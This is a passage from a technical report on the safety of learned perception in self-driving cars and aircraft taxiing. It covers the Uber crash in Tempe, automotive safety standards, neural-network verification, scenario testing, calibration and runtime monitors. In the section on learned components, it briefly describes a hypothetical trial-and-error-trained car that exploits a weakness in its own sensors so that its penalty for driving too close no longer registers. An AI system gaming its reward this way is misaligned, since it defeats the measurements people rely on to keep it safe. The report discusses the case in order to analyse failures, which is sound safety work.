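| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the woman's earlier positions and, with nothing to compare, predicted that she would stay where she was. When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along her lane like other traffic. So for more than four seconds, while she walked across the road, the software never predicted that she would cross it.

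The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression". The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software waited while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the wait began. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

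Uber allowed its software to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. At the speed of first detection, 19.8 metres per second, the stopping distance is

19.8² ÷ (2 × 7) = 28 metres.

This assumes full braking from the first instant. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. The car would have travelled about 25 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, or 41 metres altogether. It was 107 metres from the woman when radar detected her and 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. Even within Uber's limits, it could have started to brake about 2.2 seconds before impact and still stopped short of her, but by 1.2 seconds before impact, with 22 metres left, it was too late to stop in time.

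The four seconds before the one-second wait mattered more than the wait itself, which has attracted a lot of attention. If the software had begun braking at 1.2 seconds under its own limits, the car would still have reached the woman's position at 30 to 35 miles per hour, because the braking built up slowly. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second squared in each second. With that change and no wait, the speed would have been about 22 miles per hour. These estimates don't account for the extra time a slower car would have given her to walk clear.

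That extra time might have been enough. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, with its system braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. This result is probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally and because the car was moving at about 43 miles per hour, the top speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model, and the car either avoided the dummy or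 slowed considerably before hitting it.

### The classifier and the rules around it

The NTSB says that developing automated driving systems relies on machine learning, and labelling objects is the task most likely to use it. The classifier never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and it kept changing the label it gave her. Under ISO 21448, both errors would be performance insufficiencies, and the triggering condition would be a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

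Uber's engineers chose the rules that made these mistakes dangerous. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, describes them. The software discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It had no provision for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, although it might have predicted the woman's path from her speed if it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout. In an emergency, it waited one second before responding. If full braking couldn't prevent a collision, it didn't brake hard to make the collision less severe.

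None of these rules would count as AI under the definition in ISO/PAS 8800. An engineer could have found the most harmful one with a short test that needed no images. The test would give the prediction software an object that moves steadily sideways and changes its label every half-second, then check whether the software still predicts that the object will keep moving. Uber's rule would have failed at the first change of label.

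The situation was also already known. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of the road, and Uber's training prepared them for it. Under ISO 21448, this was a known hazardous scenario, not one of the unknown ones in area 3, and the software's designers had left it to the operator.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, expect people to cross anywhere, and brake without waiting. It then ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, the software labelled the woman correctly when she was 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself on a case it already knew. The new version also got the label right, so the test doesn't show how much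 the new rules alone would have helped. Testing that would require combining the old labels with the new rules. Keeping her earlier positions would probably have helped, but the software might still have expected a "bicycle" to follow its lane.

Uber also told NTSB that dropping the one-second wait had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. At that point Uber was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A false alarm at 45 miles per hour, with other cars close behind, would be more dangerous, and the loop provides little evidence about how often that would happen.

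### The inattentive operator

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had a television programme streaming on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. Investigators who visited the site at night found that the street lights lit the road well and that it looked much brighter than in the car's video.

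The evidence supports this finding. The timing also shows that Uber's design relied heavily on the operator, since the software waited for her to act but did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing causes. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. NTSB noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation and miss more failures when failures are rare. It listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, as a further factor.

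Salay and colleagues had warned the year before that people may stop supervising a system because they overestimate its abilities, and that this can cause harm without any malfunction. They recommended broadening the definition of "hazard" in ISO 26262 to include this danger. Engineers now address it under ISO 21448, which covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. One example in that standard resembles the Tempe crash. A car steers wrongly while its driver isn't paying attention, and the camera meant to detect inattention misses it. Uber's camera couldn't have alerted anyone because nobody was watching its footage during the drive. The company later installed one that warns operators when they look away for several seconds.

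A driverless taxi has no operator who can intervene or be blamed for not intervening. If Uber had put the same software in one, the woman would have been in the same danger even if everyone at the company had been careful that night.

### Does a learned component fail in new ways?

The Tempe crash tests a claim by Salay and colleagues that failure analysis is no different for a learned component than for ordinary software. They accepted that learned components have faults of their own, such as a bad training set. But they argued that these faults can only raise the error rate, and so lead to just one failure mode, an incorrect output for some input. Ordinary software mostly fails in the same way, so they concluded that the existing recommendations in ISO 26262 apply.

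Salay and colleagues also considered stranger cases, such as a car trained by trial and error with penalties for driving too close to other cars. The car might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. The researchers traced this to a fault in how the designers set the penalties, so they thought the standard could still handle it.

The Tempe crash partly supports them. The classifier gave wrong answers, and a conventional program could have given the same ones. But "incorrect output" is too broad to be a useful row in a failure table. The labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" were all wrong, and they led to different predictions. Each change of label caused a further problem by erasing the woman's earlier positions. An analysis that considered one wrong label at a time would have missed this.

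An average error rate hides such differences too. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines models that plan a car's path from noisy sensor data. It points out that two kinds of disturbance can produce the same average path error but different risks, if one causes mostly minor failures and the other mostly severe ones. Engineers who recorded both as "wrong path" would give them the same priority.

The argument that learned components are different depends more on what causes their outputs than on the outputs themselves. Nolte and colleagues explain that large models can contain up to trillions of interacting numbers, so engineers can't follow how an input leads to an output. A slight change in the input can also change the output considerably. Someone reviewing an ordinary program can often find the point where its behaviour changes and test on both sides of it. If a learned classifier recognises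 a woman with a bicycle, the reviewer can't assume that it will also recognise a similar woman a metre further on.

However, Nolte and colleagues warn against attributing every problem to machine learning. Much of the uncertainty comes from the open world and would affect a conventional program as well. For example, Uber's failure to provide for people crossing in the middle of the road was a gap in programmed rules.

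Salay and colleagues were therefore right that the outputs can be analysed in the usual way, provided that engineers break "incorrect output" into useful categories. For a pedestrian detector, these could include a missed person, a person who isn't there, a wrong label, a wrong position or speed, a late report, and a label that keeps changing. Engineers can work out how each would affect the planner before training the detector. The causes are harder to list. Salay and colleagues recommended fault-detection tools designed for machine learning, such as one that traces wrong labels back to bad training data. These tools can find only some of the causes, and without a full list engineers can't use the table to work out how often each failure will occur. They can still use it to make failures less dangerous. In 2017, Uber's engineers could have listed "label keeps changing" and fixed the rule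 that made it deadly, without foreseeing that a woman pushing a bicycle would trigger it.

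## Verification: what tests and proofs can show

A programmer could have read and tested Uber's rule for discarding an object's earlier positions, but the classifier that kept changing the object's label has no such rule to inspect. Engineers can still test a learned component and sometimes prove mathematical statements about it, but they cannot use several of the methods they rely on for conventional code.

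### Techniques that need readable code

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in ISO 26262. Of these, 34 apply to single units, the smallest parts of a program that engineers design and test separately. A pedestrian detector would be one unit. Salay and colleagues found that engineers can't use about 40 per cent of the 34 techniques (13 or 14) on a learned component, even with adaptation. Engineers can use the other 20 or so, some of them only after adapting them.

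Code review can confirm that the program running a neural network multiplies and adds correctly, but the network's behaviour depends on its parameters. VGG-16, an image classifier, has 138 million of them. Reading one per second would take more than four years, and the reviewer could not tell whether each value was right.

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. In a conventional program, an untested branch may contain an undiscovered mistake. A typical image network, however, performs the same calculations on every image, so engineers could reach full coverage with one photograph of an empty road, without showing the detector a pedestrian. That photograph runs every line. It also runs both branches of ReLU, a function many networks use to keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, because a single image produces thousands of numbers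 of both kinds.

Testers could count the combinations of positive and negative node values that their tests produce in a neural network. But a network with only 300 such nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits, which is too many to test.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a follow-up to Salay and colleagues' analysis, adapts the software requirements of ISO 26262 one by one and proposes new ones where it finds gaps. It describes the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as still at an early stage, and many of its own proposals as ongoing research.

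### Working a proof by hand

A test checks one input at a time, while a formal proof can cover infinitely many. The property that researchers most often try to prove about image networks is local robustness, which means that small changes to an image don't change the answer. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer for image *x*, the network is locally robust at *x* within a distance ε if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε.

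The distance ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel. The definition therefore covers every image produced by brightening or darkening each pixel by up to ε.

An invented network small enough to check by hand looks at two neighbouring pixels with brightness *a* and *b*, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It has two ReLU nodes and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)

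*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The network reports a person if *y* is at least 0.3. One of the two nodes is always zero, so *y* is the difference in brightness between the pixels.

Suppose a woman in a dark coat stands in front of a bright wall, with *a* = 0.8 for the wall and *b* = 0.2 for the coat. The output is 0.6, so the network reports her. If ε is 0.1, *a* can fall to 0.7 and *b* can rise to 0.3, so *a* − *b* is at least 0.4. The output therefore stays above 0.3, which proves that the network reports her in every image within that distance. At ε = 0.16 the property fails, because *a* = 0.64 and *b* = 0.36 give an output of 0.28. An input that violates the property is called a counterexample.

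Now suppose she wears a grey coat in front of a grey wall, with *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.45. The output is 0.05, so the network misses her. With ε = 0.1, *a* − *b* lies between −0.15 and 0.25, so either node could be active. A quick method that bounds each node separately gives *h*₁ ≤ 0.25 and *h*₂ ≤ 0.15, so *y* ≤ 0.40. Because this bound is above 0.3, it doesn't show whether the answer can change. The bound is too loose because the two nodes are never active together. The tool tightens it by treating the two cases separately. If *a* ≥ *b*, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* ≤ 0.25. If *a* < *b*, then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* ≤ 0.15. Both bounds are below 0.3, so no change within ε alters the answer.

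The network is therefore provably robust at this image even though its answer is wrong for the image and every variation the proof covers, because local robustness only requires the answer to stay the same.

### From collision avoidance to image networks

Each node that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so a network with *n* such nodes can require checking 2ⁿ cases. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), dedicated tools at the time could handle only very small networks, for example with one layer of 10 to 20 nodes. The paper's own method lets nodes break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into two cases only when repairs don't work. This avoids most of the splitting in practice, although the worst cases remain very slow.

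Katz and colleagues tried the method on 45 networks with 300 nodes each, which together formed an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and advises either a turn or "clear of conflict". The researchers proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course.

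These are genuine safety requirements. Each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can define "far away" as a range of distances, and the proof covers every encounter in that range. Researchers working on cameras mostly prove only local robustness, because nobody can define "pedestrian" as a range of pixel values.

The tools have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools that competed in July 2026. The original runs on the collision-avoidance networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. At the competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The table gives the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

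| Network | What may change | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | Ranges of five flight quantities | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | Small changes to the pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
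| Indoor object classifiers, up to 7.4 million parameters | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, up to 1.8 million parameters | Each pixel by up to 1 to 15 units | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | Each pixel by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size alone doesn't make a network hard to verify, since the tool settled every question about the largest network but left 77 open for the smallest image networks. The rows can't be compared fairly, though, because whoever proposed each set of questions chose its difficulty, and the transformer set leaves out images that a simple method could already handle. The percentages measure what the tools can do, not how robust image networks are in general.

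The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for vehicles. Two of the three classifiers read more than 95 per cent of German signs correctly in ordinary tests. But the tool found altered images that changed the classifier's answer for 36 of the 45 questions, and no tool proved robustness for any of the 45. The classifiers restrict most of their parameters to +1 or −1 to save computing power, so ordinary networks may do better.

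The indoor classifiers are meant for robots. The tool checked them for camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of 0.00025 degrees, and still found six counterexamples. However, the checks let each pixel vary separately between the darkest and brightest values it takes during the movement, so some counterexamples may be images that no camera position could produce.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for such classifiers on the small images of CIFAR-10. One classifier, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255, was correct on 83.54 per cent of the images and both correct and provably robust on 66.04 per cent. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.19 and 35.49 per cent. A carmaker would be unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy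 in a pedestrian detector in return for a proof of robustness.

Engineers would also have to trust the tool. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for the winner and 94 for the fourth-placed tool in the main track. The runner-up had none, although its developers built it in two months, mainly by having an AI model write the code. These counts include only mistakes that someone can detect. The tenth-placed tool reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, compared with the winner's 123. Nobody refuted those proofs, but the transformer set leaves out nearly all images with an easily found counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to expose. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that others can check independently. Rounding is another difficulty, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the computer in the vehicle rounds every result.

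### What a proof about pixels leaves out

A proof of local robustness, even a flawless one, covers only images very close to one photograph. Suppose the woman's coat has a brightness of 40 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the wall behind her has a brightness of 200. If she moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along one edge of the coat change by 160. In the traffic-sign questions, each pixel could change by at most 15. A proof with that limit would not cover the shifted image of the woman or a photograph of another person in a wheelchair.

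Proving that a network is robust around every image in the test set leaves most street scenes uncovered, because they differ too much from all of those images. Such proofs are still useful for small disturbances, such as electronic noise in the camera, and failed proofs reveal fragile networks.

Researchers can make the question more meaningful by adding a second network that draws the images. One set in the 2026 competition joins a generator, which draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, to a network that estimates the distance from the drawing. Four other numbers control the rest of the scene. The tools had to show that the estimate stays close to the true distance over a range of distances and scenes. The two best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. An engineer can interpret a wrong distance much more easily than a changed pixel, but these proofs cover only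 images the generator can draw.

### Closed-loop analysis and TaxiNet

A vehicle can tolerate many perception errors. If it misestimates the centre of the lane from one camera image, it may correct the error using the next image before it has moved far. Closed-loop analysis therefore includes the controller and the vehicle's motion, to check whether the vehicle stays safe despite the errors.

Researchers have studied this repeatedly with TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line while it taxis. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a network of 24 layers that looks at an image and returns two numbers: the distance from the centre line in metres, *p*, and the angle to it in degrees, θ. In the version tested in *SAVER* (2024), a simple rule turns these into a steering angle:

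φ = −0.74*p* − 0.44θ.

An aircraft 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it gets a steering angle of −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees, which turns it back towards the line.

Under this steering rule, an error repeated in every image matters more than an error in one image. If the network misjudges the position by 3 metres in a single image, the steering is wrong by about 2.2 degrees until the next image arrives. At 5 metres per second and ten images a second, the nose wheel moves less than 2 centimetres sideways in that time. If the network is wrong by 3 metres in the same direction in every image, the aircraft settles 3 metres from the line, because the network's estimate then places it on the line. Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the line.

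*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) tested this requirement in a flight simulator. Software chose conditions such as the aircraft's starting position and direction, and TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they couldn't tailor their first tests to the training data. They also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway, but dropped it from the tests because it made almost no difference.

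*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) works backwards from failure to find the starting positions from which a camera-guided aircraft will leave the runway. It compares this aircraft with an ideal one that always has its true position. Using the camera made the outcome worse mainly near the runway's edges, and the outcome also depended on how far along the runway the aircraft started. In one case, the network misidentified a painted marking as the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. Testing the network alone would have revealed some large errors there, but not that they would cause this failure.

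*SAVER* uses random sampling. Its example starts with the aircraft 5 metres off the line, adds random noise to every pixel and checks whether the aircraft is within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres. The number of simulated runs needed is

*n* ≥ ln(2/β) ÷ 2*m*²,

where *m* is the margin of error in the estimated probability and β is the chance of a misleading sample. For *m* = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this gives 381 runs. The aircraft could not get within 1 metre with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The method works for a network of any size because it never looks inside. However, a margin of 0.1 is far too wide for a safety target, and narrowing it to 0.001 would take 3.8 million runs.

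*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the aircraft's possible positions into a small number of states and replaces TaxiNet with a table of the probabilities that it identifies each state correctly or mistakes it for another. The aircraft's movement is then a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Engineers can calculate the exact probability that the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway. But unless they add some memory of earlier steps to the states, the model treats errors in successive images as independent, so it would underestimate the danger from a marking that causes errors for several seconds.

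*Assumption Generation* leaves the network out of its analysis and calculates what the network's outputs would have to satisfy for the aircraft to meet two limits on position and angle. An industry partner based these limits on the taxiway's dimensions. The method turns a vague demand for good perception into an exact requirement, but someone still has to show that the network meets it.

A related image-based taxiing controller appeared in the 2026 competition, again joined to a generator that produces the camera images. The tools had to show that the steering stays within a band around a simple formula, and several proved 59 of the 60 cases and refuted the other. Engineers can use such a formula to analyse the aircraft's motion by standard methods. However, the generator represents all changes in the surroundings by two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8, and the proof would not cover snow on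 the runway if the generator could not produce images of it.

### Choosing scenarios to test

A city street is harder to model than a taxiway, so developers of road vehicles depend more on scenario-based testing. They need a measure of how much they have tested. Situation coverage, one such measure, divides the conditions into a grid and counts the cells that contain at least one test.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes such grids for damaged or obstructed cameras. It lists 22 problems in five groups, from manufacturing differences to electromagnetic interference, and gives each problem two or three levels. A lens, for example, can be normal, slightly scratched or badly scratched. Combining the levels within each group, and leaving out combinations that make no sense, gives 72,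 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations.

Each situation becomes part of a requirement. In the paper's example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must correctly locate the pedestrians on or near it under the conditions in a given row of the grid. Separate requirements are more useful than one for all conditions because the test team can report, for example, that the detector works with a slightly scratched lens but fails with a badly scratched one.

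If the engineers treat the five groups separately, they have 252 situations to test. But a scratched lens and poor light belong to different groups, and the scratch may matter most at night, when it scatters the headlights of oncoming cars. Combining all five groups gives 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24, or about 81 million situations, not counting variations in pedestrians. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise the problem but leave choosing the most critical combinations to future work. Their position paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the grids find failures that other tests miss.

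A full grid is also weaker evidence than it appears, because one successful test is enough to fill a cell. The cell for "low light, clean lens" covers people in any coat or posture, on any street. The grid also omits reflections that produce ghost images, because the list of camera problems used to build it covers only regular kinds of damage. Coverage is most informative when it is low, since empty cells identify conditions that nobody has tested.

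### Errors that occur together

Testing millions of scenarios with realistic images takes a lot of computing power. Developers can avoid most of that computation with a perception error model, which skips the images and gives the planner a list of objects with deliberate mistakes. The model might remove a pedestrian from 1 per cent of the frames, shift another by half a metre and mislabel a third pedestrian as a bicycle. Engineers can use it to find planning rules that turn small mistakes into dangerous ones, such as the rule in Uber's software.

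The results depend heavily on how the mistakes are spread over time. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames, and the taxi will hit her only if it misses her in ten frames in a row. If the frames are independent, the probability is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

which is negligible for any fleet. If the errors occur together, so that the detector either sees her in all ten frames or misses her in all ten, the probability is still 1 per cent. A case in between is a detector that, after missing her once, has a 90 per cent chance of missing her in the next frame. The probability is then 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4 per cent.

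| How the misses occur | Missed in one frame | Missed in all ten frames | Expected cases among a million pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | Practically none |
| Each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another | 1% | 0.4% | About 3,900 |
| In all ten frames or none | 1% | 1% | 10,000 |

Real errors are probably closer to the lower rows, because at ten frames a second the woman's coat and the light stay the same from frame to frame, and her outline barely changes. In the hand-worked example, the network missed the woman in the grey coat and was provably robust at that image, so it would also miss her in every later frame that differed only slightly. The classifier in Tempe made the same kind of persistent mistake.

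A miss rate measured on unrelated still images doesn't show whether a detector's misses are scattered or occur in consecutive frames. Engineers need video to follow each pedestrian and measure the longest run of frames without a detection. They can then include those runs in the error model. A model that generates each error independently will make almost any planner look safe, because a missed pedestrian is nearly always detected in the next frame. Similarly, adding a second sensor helps only when the two don't fail together.

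### Whether simulated images resemble real ones

An error model can't reveal mistakes that nobody has measured, so developers also test the detector itself on simulated images. A simulator can show a child running into the road a thousand times without endangering anyone. It also records the child's exact position, so nobody has to draw boxes around the child by hand. But the detector may respond differently to a simulated child than to a real one.

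An image classifier can lose accuracy even on real photographs if they come from a different place than its training data. The traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition were trained on German signs, and their developers also tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only sign types that also exist in Germany. The accuracy of one classifier fell from 96.45 per cent on German signs to 88.17 per cent on Belgian signs and 81.50 per cent on Chinese signs. The differences between a simulated street and a real one could easily affect a network more than the differences between these photographs.

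A simulator can be checked by rebuilding a real scene in it and comparing the detector's output on both versions. This is a better check than judging how realistic the images look, because a network may depend on textures that people don't notice. The overall miss rates should match, and the detector should miss the same people in both versions. A detector that misses cyclists in real images and children in simulated ones could have the same miss rate in both, and developers who relied on the simulator would then work on the wrong problem.

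Failures in simulation are easier to interpret than successes. If the detector misses a simulated wheelchair user at dusk, the developers can photograph a volunteer in a wheelchair at dusk on a closed track and see whether the detector misses them too. The detector may find every simulated wheelchair user only because the simulator contains just three models of wheelchair.

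## Detecting when perception cannot be trusted

Tests before release can't cover every condition a taxi will meet, so engineers also want a runtime monitor to detect when perception becomes unreliable during a journey. A car with a driver could then signal the driver to take over.

### Why a detection may be doubtful

The pedestrian detector can give something beside the road a confidence score of only 0.4 for several reasons. The sensor may be degraded, as when low sun shines into the camera and washes out the difference between a woman's coat and the wall behind her. The scene may be ambiguous, as when a sharp image shows only an elbow behind a parked van, and the elbow could belong to a person or a shop dummy. The input may also be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. For example, a human would easily recognize a person in a carnival costume, but the detector's training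 images may have contained no costumes.

The monitor sees 0.4 each time, although the remedies differ:

| Condition | Would more training images help? | What the taxi can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensor | Only if the image still contains some detail | Clean the lens, use another sensor, slow down |
| Ambiguous scene | Very little | Slow down until it has a better view |
| Out-of-distribution input | Yes, if they show similar things | Keep its distance from anything it can't identify |

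These conditions can also occur together. For example, fog degrades the image, and a foggy image is also out of distribution if the developers collected all their images in sunshine.

A low score at least signals trouble. But the detector may give a wrong answer a high score, or miss the woman completely. If it misses her, a monitor that checks only scores can't detect the error, because a person without a box has no score.

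### Calibration

A score of 0.8 from a pedestrian detector does not necessarily mean that the detection has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the detections with a score of 0.8 are real pedestrians.

To check this, developers run the detector on labelled images and group the detections by score. They then compare each group's average score with the share that is correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose 600 detections have an average score of 0.9 but only 70 per cent are correct, and another 400 have an average score of 0.6 and 55 per cent are correct. The error is

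0.6 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.55| = 0.14.

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a constant before turning it into a score. If the score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*) for a raw output *z*, an output of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90. Dividing that output by 2.6 lowers the score to 0.70. The scores become more accurate as probabilities, but the detector is no better at telling people from shadows, because dividing every output by the same constant leaves the detections in the same order.

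Calibration is also an average, so it can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose 1,000 detections have a score of 0.8. In clear weather, 779 of 950 are correct (82 per cent), and in fog, 21 of 50 are correct (42 per cent). In total, 800 of the 1,000 are correct, so the detector is perfectly calibrated at this score even though it is wrong more often than right in fog.

### Thresholds, ensembles and distances

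The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the classifier's highest confidence score falls below a threshold. This works poorly for unfamiliar objects if the classifier has to divide its confidence among the categories it knows. Many classifiers do this by giving each category a raw score *z*, calculating e^*z*, and dividing the result by the sum of e^*z* for all categories, so that the confidence scores add up to 1.

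Suppose a classifier's raw scores for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle" are 10, 6 and 6 for an ordinary pedestrian, and 1, −3 and −3 for a mattress leaning against a fence. The mattress fits none of the categories well, but the classifier's confidence in "pedestrian" is 96 per cent in both cases, because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. A monitor could use the highest raw score instead, which is 10 for the pedestrian and 1 for the mattress. But ordinary training does not ensure that unfamiliar objects get low raw scores.

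An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually on the same images but from different random starting values. If five networks all give an elbow visible behind a van a score of about 0.5 for "person", the scene is probably ambiguous. If they give someone in a costume scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, the average is again 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the training images didn't settle the question. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and they can still all make the same mistake without disagreeing. For example, all five may miss a wheelchair user if the training images contained none.

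A third approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. With only two features, the calculation is easy to follow. Suppose the features of the training pedestrians average 4 and 2, with typical spreads of 1 and 0.5. A new image has features 6 and 4. Dividing each difference by its spread gives a distance of

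√[((6 − 4) ÷ 1)² + ((4 − 2) ÷ 0.5)²] = √20 ≈ 4.5.

If nearly all pedestrians in the training data lie within a distance of 3, the monitor flags a new image that lies farther away. The usual version, called Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for features that tend to rise and fall together.

The network learned these features to tell its training categories apart, so they may not capture what makes a new image unusual. The features of a street in thick fog could be close to those of an empty street, since neither image has many edges. The distance would then be small even though the camera can't see the car ahead.

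### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which KnowNo uses to decide when a robot should ask for help, gives a list of possible answers instead of one. Engineers choose α, the share of cases in which they will accept a list without the right answer. They then take *n* labelled calibration examples kept out of training and give each one a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the classifier's probability for the correct label. They sort these scores from low to high and use the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

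With 99 examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score. If that score is 0.85, the list for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier rates an object as 55 per cent pedestrian, 40 per cent bin and 5 per cent post, the list is "pedestrian or bin", and a cautious planner would slow down.

If *C*(*x*) is the list for a new image *x* and *y* is the correct label, the guarantee is

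P(*y* is in *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new image is of the same kind as the 99 calibration images, its strangeness score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95.

The guarantee assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. Thousands of frames from one sunny drive are a poor substitute for images from many drives, because successive frames are nearly identical. A new city or the first snow of winter breaks the assumption, so the guarantee does not cover out-of-distribution inputs, the ones engineers most want to catch.

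Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all images. If 2 per cent of images show fog, the list could omit the right label in every one of them and still meet a 95 per cent target by including it in 97 per cent of the others. Very high targets also need a lot of data. To limit errors to one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 calibration examples. With fewer, the method can meet the target only by listing every possible label.

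Engineers can use the same calculation to flag any image that is stranger than 99 per cent of the calibration images. This limits false alarms to about 1 per cent of normal images, but it doesn't guarantee catching any particular share of abnormal ones.

### A limit on learning to detect the unfamiliar

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated whether more data or a better algorithm could close that gap. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), defines the task as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal examples, gets as close as desired to the best achievable result as the number of examples grows. The same guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for every combination of normal and abnormal data under consideration.

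A mathematical proof shows that no algorithm trained only on normal inputs can learn the best way to detect abnormal ones for every possible combination of the two. One obstacle is that normal and abnormal inputs can overlap. Suppose 2 per cent of normal frames and 50 per cent of abnormal frames are the same plain grey. If 1 per cent of all frames are abnormal, normal grey frames make up 1.98 per cent of the total and abnormal grey frames 0.5 per cent, so the monitor should treat grey frames as normal. If 20 per cent are abnormal, normal grey frames make up 1.6 per cent and abnormal ones 10 per cent, so the monitor should flag grey frames. The training data contain only normal frames, so they are identical in both cases, and collecting more wouldn't show which answer is right.

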